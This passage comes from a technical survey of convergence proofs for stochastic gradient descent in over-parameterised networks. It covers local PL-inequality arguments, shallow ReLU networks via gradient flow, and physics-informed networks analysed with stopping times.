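E[L(k+1) 1ₖ₊₁ | the past] ≤ ρ L(k) 1ₖ, with ρ = 1 − ηα + (η²/2)C(2C + σ).

The theorem allows η up to the smaller of 1/α and α/(4C(2C + σ)). With C = 1, σ = 1 and α = 0.5, the limit is 1/24, which gives ρ ≈ 0.982. The restricted expectation of the loss then falls by a factor of 1,000 in about 376 steps. The value of η that minimises ρ is 1/6, four times the limit, and with it the same reduction takes about 163 steps.

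### Two ways of leaving

The expected length of a step is at most η(√(2C) + √σ) times the expected square root of the loss. On runs still in the ball, the contraction bounds this by

η(√(2C) + √σ) ρ^(k/2) √L(0).

These bounds form a geometric series, so the expected total movement is finite. In the example, with η = 1/24, it is at most about 11√L(0).

An and Lu use this to keep the weights in the inner ball of radius R − 1. A run can leave the inner ball by jumping over the shell, which takes a step of length at least 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability of such a jump is at most the expected step length. Alternatively, the run can land in the shell, where the loss is at least M₀. The probability of that at step k+1 is at most ρᵏ⁺¹L(0)/M₀. Adding both bounds over all steps gives

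P(leaving) ≤ η(√(2C) + √σ)√L(0)/(1 − √ρ) + ρL(0)/((1 − ρ)M₀).

With M₀ = 1, the example gives about 11√L(0) + 54L(0). Keeping this below 10% requires an initial loss of at most 0.000076, and keeping it below 1% requires at most about 0.0000008. The printed proof has L(0) instead of √L(0) in the first term. The theorem still holds after this is corrected, but the permitted initial loss then shrinks like δ² instead of δ.

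By the theorem, for every δ there is an ε such that, if L(0) ≤ ε, SGD stays in the inner ball with probability at least 1 − δ. On almost every run that stays there, the loss goes to zero faster than β⁻ᵏ for any β below 1/ρ, and the weights converge to a single point.

### The shell is a problem, but the proof can do without it

The third assumption conflicts with over-parameterisation. In a linear model with more weights than examples, the exact fits form an affine subspace. If the ball contains one exact fit, this subspace also crosses the shell, and the loss is zero where it crosses. Wojtowytsch adapts a theorem of Cooper to show that the exact fits of a smooth and sufficiently expressive model typically form an unbounded surface.

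An and Lu verify the assumption for Chatterjee's network only after restricting the weights to a set they call "somewhat artificial". In this set, the input to every first-layer neuron is at least a fixed multiple of the weights' distance from their initial values. All predictions are then non-negative, so the set contains no exact fit if any label is negative. Nothing in SGD keeps the weights in the set either.

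The path-length argument from earlier makes the shell unnecessary, because it bounds the probability of leaving by the expected total movement divided by R. In the example this is 11√L(0)/R. For small η in general, the probability is below δ if

4L(0) ≤ R²α · δ²α/(√(2C) + √σ)².

This is Chatterjee's criterion with the right side multiplied by an extra factor that is always below δ². With δ = 0.1 and η = 1/24, the example requires an initial loss about 1,500 times smaller than full-batch descent does. The radius needed for a given initial loss grows in proportion to 1/δ, as does the radius of the ball that Liu and colleagues use for wide networks.

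The modified condition can also hold without a small initial loss. If every output weight in Chatterjee's network equals A and R stays fixed, the constants α, C and σ all grow like A². The bound on the probability of leaving the ball therefore falls like 1/A, but the learning rate must shrink like 1/A².

### What random initialisation does not provide

The probability 1 − δ in An and Lu's theorem is over the choice of batches only, and the starting weights must already satisfy the assumptions and have a small enough loss. Random initialisation does not normally produce such weights. The network's initial predictions do not depend on the labels, so L(0) is usually at least comparable to the squared size of the labels. Training first with another method could lower the loss, but the theorem would then describe only the last part of training.

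Chatterjee proves that Gaussian starting weights have a positive probability of falling in a region from which gradient descent converges, but warns that this probability can be very small. The region requires every weight after the first layer to lie between 2M and 3M for some M ≥ 1. A network with two hidden layers of five neurons has 30 such weights, and the common LeCun initialisation gives them variance 1/5. The probability that all 30 lie in the required interval is below 10⁻¹⁶², even at M = 1. Gradient descent may also converge from other starting weights, but the theorem does not cover them.

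In Chatterjee's experiments with full-batch gradient descent on networks of this size, the loss fell exponentially over several orders of magnitude when training started from the positive initialisation, but it did not consistently reach zero from standard Gaussian initialisations.

The wide-network theorems allow an ordinary random start and derive the constants in the PL inequality from the data and the width. An and Lu's theorem holds for any width, but the user must find a ball and a starting point that satisfy its conditions.

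### When minibatch noise shrinks with the loss

For least squares, the fourth assumption follows from the earlier bound on E‖g‖². If G is the largest norm of any ∇f(xᵢ) in the ball and the b examples in a batch are drawn independently, the assumption holds with σ = 2nG²/b. Wojtowytsch proves a similar bound and notes that no single G works for all weights of a deep network, because the gradients of the inner layers grow with the output weights. The weights in a ball are bounded, so G is finite there for a smooth network.

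The first assumption, not the variance bound, requires the model to fit the data. It fails if the ball contains a minimum with positive loss. At such a point ∇L = 0 but L > 0, so α = 0.

Incorrect labels in a fixed training set do no harm if the network can fit them. But training may instead add fresh random noise of variance τ² to a label each time it draws the example. The variance of g at an exact fit of the original labels is then (n/b)τ² Σᵢ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖². This is positive even though the loss on those labels is zero, so no value of σ satisfies the noise bound.

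Weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖² to the loss, causes a related problem. At the minimum of the penalised loss, the residuals are generally not zero, and the gradients of the individual examples balance the penalty only on average. The minimum of the penalised loss is positive, so the first assumption fails. Subtracting this minimum makes the loss reach zero, but the noise at that point remains, so the fourth assumption fails.

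Wojtowytsch also shows that the noise shrinks with the loss for cross-entropy. But no ball can satisfy Chatterjee's criterion in this case, because the ball would then contain a point with zero loss, and cross-entropy is always positive at finite parameters.

Noise of fixed size can also make the weights drift if the learning rate is constant. Take L = ½u² with two weights u and v, and add noise of fixed variance s² to the gradient in v. The PL inequality holds everywhere with α = 2, but v follows a random walk and eventually leaves every ball.

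### The counterexample with decaying steps

The classical remedy for persistent noise is to reduce the learning rate over time. An and Lu consider η(k) = γ/(k + k₀)^q, with ½ < q ≤ 1. If the weights stay in the ball, the expected loss falls like 1/k^q. However, the noise does not shrink, so the expected length of a step can be of order η(k). The sum of these lengths can then diverge, so we can no longer use the path-length argument to show that the weights stay in the ball.

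In Theorem 4.4, An and Lu go further and state that the weights can leave the ball with probability one. They take independent random vectors with mean zero and rotate each one to point in the direction of the first. The noise terms then add up instead of cancelling, and their sum, weighted by the learning rates, diverges. An and Lu argue that the gradients' total contribution is finite, so it cannot bring the weights back.

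This last step is wrong. The lemma used to bound the gradients requires the noise to have mean zero given the past, and after the rotation it no longer does. The theorem fails even for L = ½w² with noise ±1. The choices w(0) = 1, R = 3 and η(k) = 2/(k + 2) satisfy all the theorem's conditions. Every later step moves w part of the way towards −1 if the common direction is positive, or towards 1 if it is negative. At both points the gradient cancels the noise, and w never goes further than 2 from its start.

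Noise with mean zero given the past need not drive the weights out of the ball, because its effects partly cancel. In the example with u and v, the variance of v after many steps is s² times the sum of η(k)², which is finite for q above ½. By the maximal inequality, v is unlikely to move far if this sum is small.

*Almost sure convergence rates of stochastic gradient methods under gradient domination* (Weissmann, Klein and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result of this kind for q strictly between ½ and 1. If the weights start close enough to a suitable set of minima and the sum of η(k)² is below a constant times δ, SGD stays nearby with probability at least 1 − δ. Under a PL inequality, the loss on those runs falls at a rate arbitrarily close to 1/k when q is close to 1. One version of the theorem requires an isolated, bounded set of minima, which over-parameterised models usually lack.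 The other instead assumes a gradient inequality wherever the loss is close to its lowest value.

*On the almost sure convergence of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex problems* (Mertikopoulos, Hallak and colleagues, 2020) had earlier treated minima around which the loss curves upwards in every direction. Minima on a surface of exact fits do not meet that condition, because the loss is constant along the surface.

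## Shallow ReLU networks: following a continuous path

The proofs so far bound what SGD does at each step. In *Improved Overparametrization Bounds for Global Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Polaczyk and Cyranka (2022) first prove that, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the loss decays exponentially along every continuous path of a generalised gradient flow. They then show that SGD with a small enough learning rate stays close to such a path until the loss is below any chosen ε. The required width is of order n^1.25, up to logarithmic factors.

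The network is f(x) = Σₛ vₛσ(wₛ·x), and training changes both layers. Under LeCun initialisation, the entries of wₛ start as Gaussians with variance 1/d and the output weights vₛ as Gaussians with variance 1/m. The labels are bounded. The inputs are independent, uniformly random points on a sphere of radius √d, where d is at most n and at least some fixed positive power of n. Polaczyk and Cyranka prove the theorem only for these inputs, but expect it to extend to other sub-Gaussian inputs, whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's.

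### A gradient flow for a loss with kinks

Gradient flow, dw/dt = −∇L, is undefined at weights where a ReLU neuron's input is exactly zero. This matters because the path can stay at such points instead of only crossing them. For example, with L = |u|, the flow from u = 1 reaches the kink at u = 0 at time 1 and stays there, because the slopes on both sides push it back towards zero.

The Clarke subdifferential ∂L replaces the gradient by a set. It contains every limit of gradients from nearby points where L is differentiable, and all weighted averages of these limits. For |u| at zero it is the interval [−1, 1], and for ReLU at zero it is [0, 1]. The flow becomes a differential inclusion,

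dw/dt ∈ −∂L(w) for almost every t,

which lets the path choose any direction in the set. For |u| the path can choose velocity zero at the kink and rest there. Solutions need not be unique. For L = −|u|, a path that starts at zero can leave in either direction or wait. The theorem therefore covers every solution.

Polaczyk and Cyranka also need the loss to decrease along these paths. By a chain rule from Davis and colleagues, the loss of such a network decreases at a rate equal to the squared speed of the weights for almost every time t.

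### The output layer supplies the lower bound

Let H be the n-by-m matrix of hidden-layer outputs, with entries σ(wₛ·xᵢ), and let κ be the smallest singular value of Hᵀ. The gradient with respect to the output weights is Hᵀr. It contains no derivative of σ, so it has a single value even at a kink. Every element g of ∂L therefore satisfies

‖g‖² ≥ ‖Hᵀr‖² ≥ κ²‖r‖² = 2κ²L.

This is a PL inequality with κ² in place of λmin(K). The matrix HHᵀ is the part of K that comes from the output weights. When Du and colleagues trained both layers, they dropped this part and used the part from the hidden weights. Polaczyk and Cyranka instead use HHᵀ and drop the part from the hidden weights.

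Their choice makes it unnecessary to count flipped neurons. ReLU has a kink but no jump, so H changes continuously with the weights. Weyl's inequality says that a singular value moves by at most the spectral norm of the change in the matrix. With X for the matrix of inputs and W for the matrix of hidden weights,

|κ(t) − κ(0)| ≤ ‖H(t) − H(0)‖ ≤ ‖X‖ ‖W(t) − W(0)‖,

where the last norm is the Euclidean distance that the hidden weights have moved.

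Under LeCun initialisation, the diagonal entries of HHᵀ are about m/2, while those of the hidden-weight part are about d/2. The output weights therefore account for most of the fitting in a wide network. If the hidden weights were frozen, H would be constant and training would be ordinary linear regression, which converges whenever κ > 0. The rest of the proof shows that the hidden weights move too little to prevent convergence.

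### One inequality for the whole path

Each layer's speed depends on the size of the other. The hidden weights move at a speed of at most ‖X‖‖v‖√(2L), and the output weights at most ‖X‖‖W‖√(2L). Both bounds contain √L, so it is natural to measure progress by

I(t) = the integral of √L from 0 to t.

Grönwall's lemma, which turns a bound on a quantity's growth rate into a bound on the quantity itself, then gives

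‖X‖ ‖W(t) − W(0)‖ ≤ ½(c₁I + c₂I²) exp(cI²),

with c₁ = 2√2‖X‖²‖v(0)‖, c₂ = 2‖X‖³‖W(0)‖ and c = ‖X‖². The c₁ term comes from the initial output weights, and the c₂ term from what the output weights gain during training.

Write κ₀ for κ(0). Since I′ = √L, combining this bound with the PL inequality leaves a differential inequality in I alone:

I′ ≤ √L(0) · exp(−κ₀²t + κ₀t(c₁I + c₂I²)exp(cI²)).

If I becomes large, the exponent turns positive and the bound explodes. But as long as the positive part is at most half the size of the negative part, I′ is at most √L(0)·exp(−κ₀²t/2), and I cannot exceed 2√L(0)/κ₀². The argument closes if the positive part is still small enough at that value, which holds when

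(√L(0)·c₁/κ₀³ + L(0)·c₂/κ₀⁵) · exp(4cL(0)/κ₀⁴) < 1/8.

Everything in this condition is known at initialisation. When it holds, every solution exists for all time and satisfies L(t) ≤ L(0)exp(−κ₀²t).

### Constants from random matrices

For random data and weights, ‖X‖ is of order √n, ‖W(0)‖ of order √m and ‖v(0)‖ of order one. The initial loss is of order n, up to a logarithmic factor. It is harder to show that κ₀² is at least a constant times m.

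Polaczyk and Cyranka take the average of HHᵀ over random neurons and expand ReLU in Hermite polynomials, which expresses the average as a sum of matrices with entries proportional to (xᵢ·xⱼ)ᵏ. None of these matrices has a negative eigenvalue, so the smallest eigenvalue of any one of them is a lower bound on that of the average. A high power k makes the off-diagonal entries negligible, because |xᵢ·xⱼ| is at most d^0.75 with high probability while xᵢ·xᵢ = d. For d = √n the proof uses k = 12, so the off-diagonal entries in a row add up to at most 1/√n of the diagonal entry. A matrix Chernoff bound then extends the estimate from the average to a network with m neurons.

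With these sizes, the c₁ term in the condition requires m to be of order n, and the c₂ term requires m² to be of order n^2.5. The required width is therefore of order n^1.25, and the failure probability, over both the data and the starting weights, falls like a power of 1/n. For 1,000 examples, n^1.25 is only about 5,600, but the constant in front of it is large. At k = 12, the Hermite coefficient guarantees only κ₀² ≥ 0.00007m, which makes the constant roughly half a million.

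The Hermite estimate is specific to ReLU. The first version of the paper stated the theorem for Lipschitz activations in general, but the 2023 journal version states it for ReLU.

### A shorter path gives a smaller width

Polaczyk and Cyranka remark that a width of order n is enough if the output weights start with the smaller variance m^−1.5. However, the labels must then shrink like m^−0.25 to satisfy their assumption. With labels of fixed size, the c₂ term still requires a width of order n^1.25.

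Chatterjee's path-length argument removes this term. While κ stays above κ₀/2, the PL inequality limits the total movement of the weights to 2√2·√L(0)/κ₀, which is of order √(n/m). By Weyl's inequality, κ then changes by at most order n/√m. Since κ₀/2 is of order √m, the change stays below it if m is of order n, up to logarithms. This requires no change to the initialisation or the labels. The Grönwall bound is weaker because it allows the output weights to grow much more than they can on a path this short.

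The result depends on how fast the two layers learn relative to each other. In the 1/√m scaling of the earlier sections, both parts of K are of order one, and the same calculation gives a width of order n²/d. *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks* (Razborov, 2022) also studies gradient descent on ReLU networks whose two layers learn at different rates, for Gaussian inputs.

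If training leaves the output weights fixed, HHᵀ no longer contributes to K. The proof then has to use the derivative of σ, so it must count flips again. Here Polaczyk and Cyranka obtain a width of order n⁵/d⁴ when d is at least √n, compared with the n⁴/d³ of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi. Using the path-length bound in this case too would recover n⁴/d³.

### From the continuous path to minibatches

The transfer to SGD uses a theorem from *Convergence of constant step stochastic gradient descent for non-smooth non-convex functions* (Bianchi, Hachem and Schechtman, 2020). Joining the successive SGD weights by straight lines, with each step taking time η, gives a continuous path. By the theorem, the probability that this path stays within a given distance of some solution of the differential inclusion over any fixed time span tends to one as η goes to zero.

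The reason is that the noise averages out. Over a time t, SGD takes t/η steps, and each adds mean-zero noise of order η. The total noise is typically of order √(ηt), which goes to zero as η does.

The derivative that software returns at a kink can be misleading. Bianchi and colleagues give an example that amounts to choosing at random between the losses 2max(u, 0) and −2max(−u, 0). Their average is u, which has slope one everywhere, but if the software sets both derivatives to zero at the kink, SGD that starts at exactly u = 0 never moves. Drawing the starting weights from a distribution with a density avoids this for almost every learning rate, because the iterates then have probability zero of ever landing on a kink. On the loss ½u², for example, the rate η = 1 is an exception because it sends every starting point to zero in one step.

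Polaczyk and Cyranka apply the theorem as follows.

1. Choose a bounded set of good starting weights. All continuous solutions from this set stay in a larger bounded region, and their loss decays at some common rate γ.
2. Let T be the time by which all these solutions have reached a loss of ε/2. It is log(2L₀/ε)/γ, where L₀ is the largest loss in the starting set.
3. Let G bound the slope of the loss near the region. Two points within ε/(2G) of each other then differ in loss by at most ε/2.
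4. Choose η so small that SGD stays this close to a continuous solution up to time T, with probability at least 1 − δ. Its loss at that time is then at most ε.

The theorem of Bianchi and colleagues also requires that the loss not grow too fast far from the origin, and a network's squared loss grows faster than this allows. The proof therefore modifies the loss so that it falls smoothly to zero outside the region. This change does not affect SGD while it stays close to the path.

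The argument works for any batch size because the limit depends only on the average gradient. It also applies to deep networks and other losses if someone first proves exponential decay for the continuous path.

### No explicit learning rate, and no limit at zero

The theorem guarantees that a suitable η exists but gives no formula for it. The permitted η can depend on the data, the width, the batch size, δ and ε. Smaller batches give noisier gradients and may need a smaller η, but the theorem does not quantify this.

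The theorem also guarantees only that the loss reaches ε at step T/η, in the present scaling, and does not cover later steps. A smaller ε may require a smaller η, so the theorem does not show that the loss goes to zero for any fixed learning rate. Polaczyk and Cyranka call the convergence linear because T grows like log(1/ε), but the number of steps, T/η, can grow much faster if η has to shrink with ε.

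Elkabetz and Cohen (2021), in *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, give an explicit learning rate for full-batch gradient descent on twice-differentiable losses. If no eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is below −q, then following the flow closely up to time t requires a learning rate that shrinks like exp(−qt). At t = T this factor is ε^(q/γ), and the required closeness contributes another factor of ε, so in this worst case the number of steps grows like a power of 1/ε. The curvature along the actual path can be much milder, as Elkabetz and Cohen show for networks that start near zero. They knew of no comparable bound for differential inclusions.

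The transfer does not use the fact that minibatch noise vanishes at interpolation. For smooth activations, one could choose ε small enough for the local argument of the previous section to apply, use the transfer to reach ε, and then use the local contraction to take the loss to zero at the same learning rate. This does not work directly with ReLU, because the local argument needs a Lipschitz gradient.

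The printed proof places the words "for almost every η" inside the probability, which would mean that, with high probability, a single draw of the starting weights and batches works for almost all small learning rates at once. The argument supports a weaker statement, in which the data determine the range of permitted learning rates, and each rate in that range succeeds with high probability over the starting weights and batches.

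### Experiments with one and both layers

Polaczyk and Cyranka trained ReLU networks on 200 random unit vectors, labelling a random half +1 and the rest −1. They compared training both layers, at a learning rate of 0.002, with training only the hidden layer, at 0.15. In the second case, they fixed half of the output weights at 1/√m and half at −1/√m. All runs used momentum of 0.9 and full batches of 200, so the experiments do not test the transfer to minibatches.

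A run counted as successful if ‖r‖/‖y‖ fell below 0.0025. The two methods succeeded about equally often over ten runs of 50,000 steps for each combination of width and input dimension. A width of about n/d appeared to be enough. In 20 dimensions, n/d is 10 neurons, while n^1.25 is about 750. The proof does not apply at such small widths, because HHᵀ is singular whenever m < n, which makes κ zero.

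At the end of training, some of the hidden inputs wₛ·xᵢ were below 10⁻⁸ in absolute value. Training only the hidden layer produced roughly ten times as many of these. An activation region is a set of weights for which the same neurons are active on each example, and the weights had apparently settled at points where several regions meet. Polaczyk and Cyranka knew of no explanation for this. Activation patterns also kept changing after the loss was close to zero.

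These observations count against applying a Hessian bound to the whole path. Elkabetz and Cohen treat ReLU networks one activation region at a time because the loss is twice differentiable inside each region. The paths in the experiments crossed many regions and ended on boundaries, where the Hessian does not exist. The ReLU proofs in the earlier sections are unaffected because they allow activation flips and only limit their number.

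Polaczyk and Cyranka also conclude that training was far from the lazy regime, because the relative change in J per step was about ten times the relative change in the loss. This is weaker evidence, since a neuron that crosses a boundary and returns on the next step changes J both times but causes no net change in K. Comparing K at the start and end of training would test laziness more directly.

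## Physics-informed networks: a stopping time for the Gram matrix

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) learns an approximate solution of a differential equation. Its loss measures how far the network is from satisfying the equation at points inside the domain and the boundary condition at points on the edge. Jin and Wu (2025), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Methods for Wide Two-Layer Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, prove that SGD brings this loss to zero when a network with one hidden layer is wide enough. In the proof, they stop the process as soon as the Gram matrix might lose its lower bound, and show that most runs never reach this stopping time. The proof is harder than for regression because the derivatives in the loss make the gradients larger and more variable.

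### Residuals and Gram matrices

Jin and Wu treat Poisson's equation, Δu = F inside a bounded domain, with u = G on its boundary. The Laplacian Δ adds up the second derivatives in the d coordinates. The network is

f(x) = (1/√m) Σₛ aₛ σ(wₛ·x̃),

where x̃ is the point x with an extra entry equal to 1, so that every neuron has a bias. The wₛ start as standard Gaussian vectors and the aₛ as random signs, and training changes both layers.

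There are n₁ points xᵢ in the interior and n₂ points yⱼ on the boundary. The residual r has one entry for each point:

- **Interior points:** (Δf(xᵢ) − F(xᵢ))/√n₁
- **Boundary points:** √(γ/n₂) · (f(yⱼ) − G(yⱼ))

The constant γ sets the weight of the boundary condition, and the loss is again L = ½‖r‖². Dividing by n₁ and n₂ turns the sums into averages, so when n₁ = n₂ = n, the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix are n times smaller than under the summed loss of the earlier sections.

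The boundary entries are ordinary regression errors. For the interior entries, differentiating the network twice gives

Δf(x) = (1/√m) Σₛ aₛ σ″(wₛ·x̃) ‖vₛ‖²,

where vₛ is wₛ without its bias entry. The weights now also appear outside the activation, as a squared length, and the gradient of this expression involves σ‴.

The chain rule still gives dr/dt = −Kr under gradient flow. Here K = Kʷ + Kᵃ, where Kʷ contains the inner products of gradients with respect to the hidden weights and Kᵃ those with respect to the output weights. Jin and Wu assume the limiting versions of both matrices are positive definite. We write λ* for the smaller of the two limiting matrices' smallest eigenvalues and λ for the sum of those two eigenvalues, so the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting K is at least λ.

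This assumption is stronger than needed for the loss to decay. A lower bound on one of the two matrices is enough, as in the regression proofs of Du and colleagues and of Polaczyk and Cyranka. Using both makes the required width depend on λ*, even if one of them is much better conditioned.

### Full-batch and implicit gradient descent

In *Gradient Descent Finds the Global Optima of Two-Layer Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Gao, Gu and Ng (2023) proved convergence for gradient flow and full-batch gradient descent. They used the activation ReLU³, max(z, 0)³. Ordinary ReLU would not work because its second derivative is zero away from the kink, so Δf would be zero almost everywhere.

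Their theorem requires a width of order (n₁ + n₂)²/(λ₀⁴δ³), up to logarithms, and a learning rate of order λ₀, according to Xu, Du and colleagues (2024) in *Convergence of Implicit Gradient Descent for Training Two-Layer Physics-Informed Neural Networks*. With n points of each kind and the summed loss, these become n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³) and λ₀/n², the same conditions as for ReLU regression in the first section. The match is natural because the third derivative of ReLU³ jumps at zero, as the first derivative of ReLU does.

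In *How does PDE order affect the convergence of PINNs?*, Song, Park and Kang (2024) extend the gradient-flow result to linear equations of any order k and to higher powers of ReLU. The power must be at least k + 1, because the loss contains k derivatives and its gradient contains one more. Their width bound depends only logarithmically on δ, but it contains the 14th power of the binomial coefficient "d + k choose d". In two dimensions, this factor is about 8 × 10¹⁰ for a second-order equation and 3 × 10¹⁶ for a fourth-order one. They recommend rewriting the equation as a system of first-order equations, for which ReLU² is enough.

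Xu and colleagues themselves study implicit gradient descent, which evaluates the gradient at the end of the step:

w(k+1) = w(k) − η∇L(w(k+1)).

In a linear model, implicit descent multiplies the residual by (I + ηK)⁻¹, which shrinks it in every direction for any η. Ordinary descent multiplies it by I − ηK and diverges if η is too large. If K has eigenvalues 10⁴ and 10⁻⁴, ordinary descent with η = 10⁻⁴ reduces the error in the slower direction by only one part in 10⁸ per step. Implicit descent can use η = 10⁴, which halves that error at each step.

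For wide PINNs with smooth activations and fixed output weights, the loss provably falls by a factor of at least 1 + ηλ₀/2 per step, whatever the value of η. However, the required width contains a term that grows like η⁴, so the theorem does not cover every learning rate for a given network. Each step also requires solving an optimisation problem, which the proof assumes is solved exactly. In an experiment on the Helmholtz equation with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, the relative error was 2.3% after 200,000 epochs at η = 0.0001 and 1.9% after 2,000 epochs at η = 0.1.

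Full-batch descent can also take larger steps than the first theorem allowed. In *Convergence Analysis of Natural Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2024) raise the permitted learning rate for ReLU³ from order λ₀ to order 1/‖K∞‖. The convergence rate still depends on λ₀.

### Heavy tails at initialisation

Jin and Wu deal with the random starting weights before they turn to the random batches.

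Each entry of K is an average over m neurons. Hoeffding's inequality applies in ReLU regression because every term of that average is bounded, but in a PINN the terms contain powers of Gaussian weights, which have no upper bound. For two interior points, Jin and Wu bound each neuron's term by a multiple of ‖wₛ‖⁶ + 1. The sixth power of a standard Gaussian has mean 15, but about one draw in 16,000 exceeds 4,096.

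They therefore use sub-Weibull random variables. A variable X is sub-Weibull of order α if, for some constant c and all t ≥ 0,

P(|X| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(t/c)^α).

Order 2 corresponds to Gaussian tails and order 1 to exponential tails, and smaller orders allow heavier tails. If X has order α, then Xᵏ has order α/k, so the sixth power of a Gaussian has order 1/3. An inequality of Kuchibhotla and Chakrabortty controls averages of such variables. For m independent variables with mean zero, a common c and order α ≤ 1, the average is at most a constant times

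c (√(t/m) + t^(1/α)/m)

in absolute value, with probability at least 1 − 2e⁻ᵗ. Hoeffding's inequality would give a term like the first one. The second comes from the heavy tails, and it shrinks faster as the width grows.

| Entry of K | Power of ‖wₛ‖ in the bound | Order α | Heavy-tail term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two interior points | 6 | 1/3 | t³/m |
| One interior, one boundary | 4 | 1/2 | t²/m |
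| Two boundary points | 2 | 1 | t/m |

To cover all entries at once, t must be of order log((n₁ + n₂)/δ). At t = 14, the two terms for a pair of interior points are equal at a width of about half a million, ignoring constants, and the Gaussian-like term dominates at larger widths. The heavy tails therefore add only logarithmic factors to the required width. Jin and Wu conclude that K starts close enough to its limit once m is of order (C⁴d²/λ*²) log³((n₁ + n₂)/δ), where C is a Lipschitz constant of the activation. Their constants may depend on d, so the factor d² may not capture the whole effect of dimension. Xu and colleagues' corresponding condition has d⁴ instead of d².

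The same inequality bounds the initial loss by order C²d² log²((n₁ + n₂)/δ). Du and colleagues used Markov's inequality for this step and got a bound proportional to 1/δ.

The proof also needs a limit on the largest starting weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, every wₛ has length at most B − 1, where

B = 1 + √(2(d+1) log(2m(d+1)/δ)).

If no neuron moves further than 1 during training, all hidden weights stay below B. One could truncate the weights at this level and go back to Hoeffding's inequality, but the bound would depend on the largest possible term, of order B⁶, instead of a typical one.

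### Which activations qualify

Jin and Wu require σ and its first three derivatives to be Lipschitz on every bounded interval, with a constant that grows at most polynomially with the interval's length. C is this constant for inputs of size up to about B. Tanh and softplus satisfy the condition with a C that does not depend on B. Because the condition is only local, it also allows activations that grow like a power of their input, which the global Lipschitz condition of Xu and colleagues excludes.

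The paper lists powers of ReLU from three upwards among the admissible activations, but the condition as written excludes ReLU³. The third derivative of ReLU³ is 0 for negative inputs and 6 for positive ones, so it is not Lipschitz near zero. ReLU⁴ and higher powers qualify. For ReLU³, the gradient of an interior residual jumps when a neuron crosses its boundary, however short the step, so one would have to count these crossings, as in the ReLU proofs.

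The condition does not guarantee that K is positive definite. Any polynomial activation satisfies it, but the gradients at all possible points then span a finite-dimensional space, so the limiting K is singular once the number of points exceeds that dimension. The theorem therefore needs a separate assumption on the two matrices.

### The stopping time

Let T be the first step at which any of these three conditions fails:

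- Every hidden weight vector is within a distance R of its starting value.
- Every output weight is within R of its starting value.
- L(k) ≤ √m L(0).

With R of order λ*/(C²B⁶), the smallest eigenvalue of each of the matrices Kʷ and Kᵃ is at least half that of its limit. So before T, the smallest eigenvalue of K is at least λ/2.

The third condition allows the loss to rise to 1,000 times its starting value in a network with a million neurons. Full-batch proofs don't need such a cap, but here it limits the error from treating the network as linear during a step. That error is proportional to L^1.5/√m, so the cap keeps it below L·√(L(0))/m^¼, a small fraction of L in a wide network. A tighter cap would reduce the error, but more runs would exceed it.

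The cap is convenient but not essential. As long as every neuron is within R of its initial value, ‖r‖ can grow by at most order √m·CB³R. Using this bound in place of the cap gives an error that the theorem's learning rate already keeps small.

### Where the batch size cancels

At each step, SGD draws b₁ interior points and b₂ boundary points at random and multiplies their contributions by n₁/b₁ and n₂/b₂. Write cᵢ for the multiplier of point i, and gᵢ for the gradient of its residual with respect to the weights of one neuron. The minibatch gradient for that neuron is the sum of cᵢrᵢgᵢ over the batch, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

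‖Σ cᵢrᵢgᵢ‖² ≤ (Σ cᵢrᵢ²) (Σ cᵢ‖gᵢ‖²).

The first factor averages to 2L over the draw. In the second factor, each interior point has ‖gᵢ‖² of order at most C²B⁶/(n₁m). There are b₁ such points, each multiplied by n₁/b₁, so b₁ cancels and their total is at most of order C²B⁶/m. For the boundary points, b₂ cancels in the same way. This gives Jin and Wu's Lemma 3.1, which states that the expected squared movement of the neuron that moves furthest in a step is at most of order η²C²B⁶L/m.

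This explains why the theorem contains no batch size, but batch size can still matter. The exact mean of the squared gradient is the squared length of the full gradient plus a variance that falls as the batch grows. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound replaces this sum with a worst case in which the gradients at all points are parallel, so a larger batch brings no benefit. The conditions are therefore those for batches of one, even when b₁ = n₁ and b₂ = n₂ and there is no sampling noise. In the analysis of Bassily and colleagues, by contrast, the best learning rate was nearly proportional to the batch size. The conditions in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Adam for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* also include the batch size.

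### Contraction before the stopping time

The same estimate bounds how much the residual changes in one step, and Lemma 3.2 combines it with the lower bound on K. Up to constants in the last two terms, the expected loss after a step is at most

(1 − ηλ + η²C⁴B¹² + η²C³B⁹·√(L(0))/m^¼) L(k).

The third term covers the squared change in the residual, including the sampling noise, and the last is the linearisation error under the cap. Both are proportional to L(k), so a constant learning rate of order λ/(C⁴B¹²) controls them, provided that m is also at least of order L(0)²/(C⁴B¹²). The result is

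E[L(k+1) 1{T > k+1} | the past] ≤ (1 − ηλ/2) L(k) 1{T > k}.

The printed proof has a gap here. It bounds the linearisation error only for steps that end before T, so it multiplies by 1{T > k+1}. This indicator depends on the next batch, but the proof still replaces the average minibatch gradient with the full gradient, which is the biased-batch problem from the second section.

The nested regions of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi close the gap. Up to constants, the theorem's conditions on η and m already ensure that a step using any batch drawn before T, whatever its size, moves each neuron by at most R. Each neuron therefore ends the step within 2R of its initial value, where the same estimates hold with slightly different constants. The stopping-time argument from the second section then applies.

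### Why most runs never stop

Repeating the contraction gives E[L(k) 1{T > k}] ≤ (1 − ηλ/2)ᵏ L(0). By Lemma 3.1, the expected movement in a step is at most of order ηCB³√(L(k)/m). Summing over all steps, as in the earlier path-length argument, gives Lemma 3.3, which bounds the expected movement up to time T by order

(CB³/λ) √(L(0)/m).

This bound applies to the largest movement of any neuron. Jin and Wu explain that bounding each neuron separately would not work. Markov's inequality would bound each neuron's probability of leaving its ball by a term of order 1/√m, and summing over m neurons would give a bound that grows like √m. Their bound on a single step is the same for every neuron, so they can take the maximum over neurons before averaging over batches.

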